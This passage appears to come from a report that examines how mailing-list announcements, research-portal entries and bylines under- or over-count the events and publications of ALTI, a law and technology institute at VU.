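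The number of messages is also a poor guide to the number of events. In late 2024, ALTI's *Law & Technology & Economics* (2024) announced three talks in one e-mail, including one that an earlier message had already advertised. By 2026 each talk usually got its own e-mail. Excluding repeats, the list carried seven messages for at least nine events between September 2024 and June 2025, and eleven messages for at least ten events between October 2025 and June 2026. Most of the increase in messages therefore reflects a change in e-mail habits. The main increase in events came in autumn 2024, when the seminar series began.

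Even a careful count of announced events includes plans that changed. In April 2026, *Yet another filler episode* (2026), an issue of Almada's newsletter AI, Law, and Otter Things, gave 15 April as the date of the ALTI talk. ALTI's invitation in late May gave 18 June. The talk was most likely postponed, in which case counting both dates would record one event twice. The two descriptions differ somewhat, though, so Almada may have spoken twice.

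The announcements don't show attendance, because they go out before each talk and don't report how many people came to earlier ones. They don't measure ALTI's research either. When Coyle or Potts speaks at VU, the research is the speaker's own, and ALTI provides the room, host and audience. A member of staff could also spend a year on an important article without sending a message to the list.

A publication count would be a better measure of research, but it is hard to produce one for ALTI. VU's research portal shows yearly output only on individual researchers' profiles and files their work under formal units, which do not include ALTI. For example, the portal entry *Roundtable of scholars and ACM on Consumer Protection* lists De Conca's 2023 talk to the Dutch consumer and markets authority under three other headings.

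Adding up the staff's individual totals would count the chapter by Leijten and Lodder twice and credit ALTI with work that its members did in other roles. Bylines are inconsistent too. Cooper's byline in the *Journal of the Copyright Society* names ALTI, and he thanks the institute for supporting his research. Schrepel's byline on *Adaptive Regulation* names the VU law faculty, Stanford and Cornell Tech, but not ALTI. A count based on bylines would include Cooper's article but not Schrepel's, although both work at the institute.
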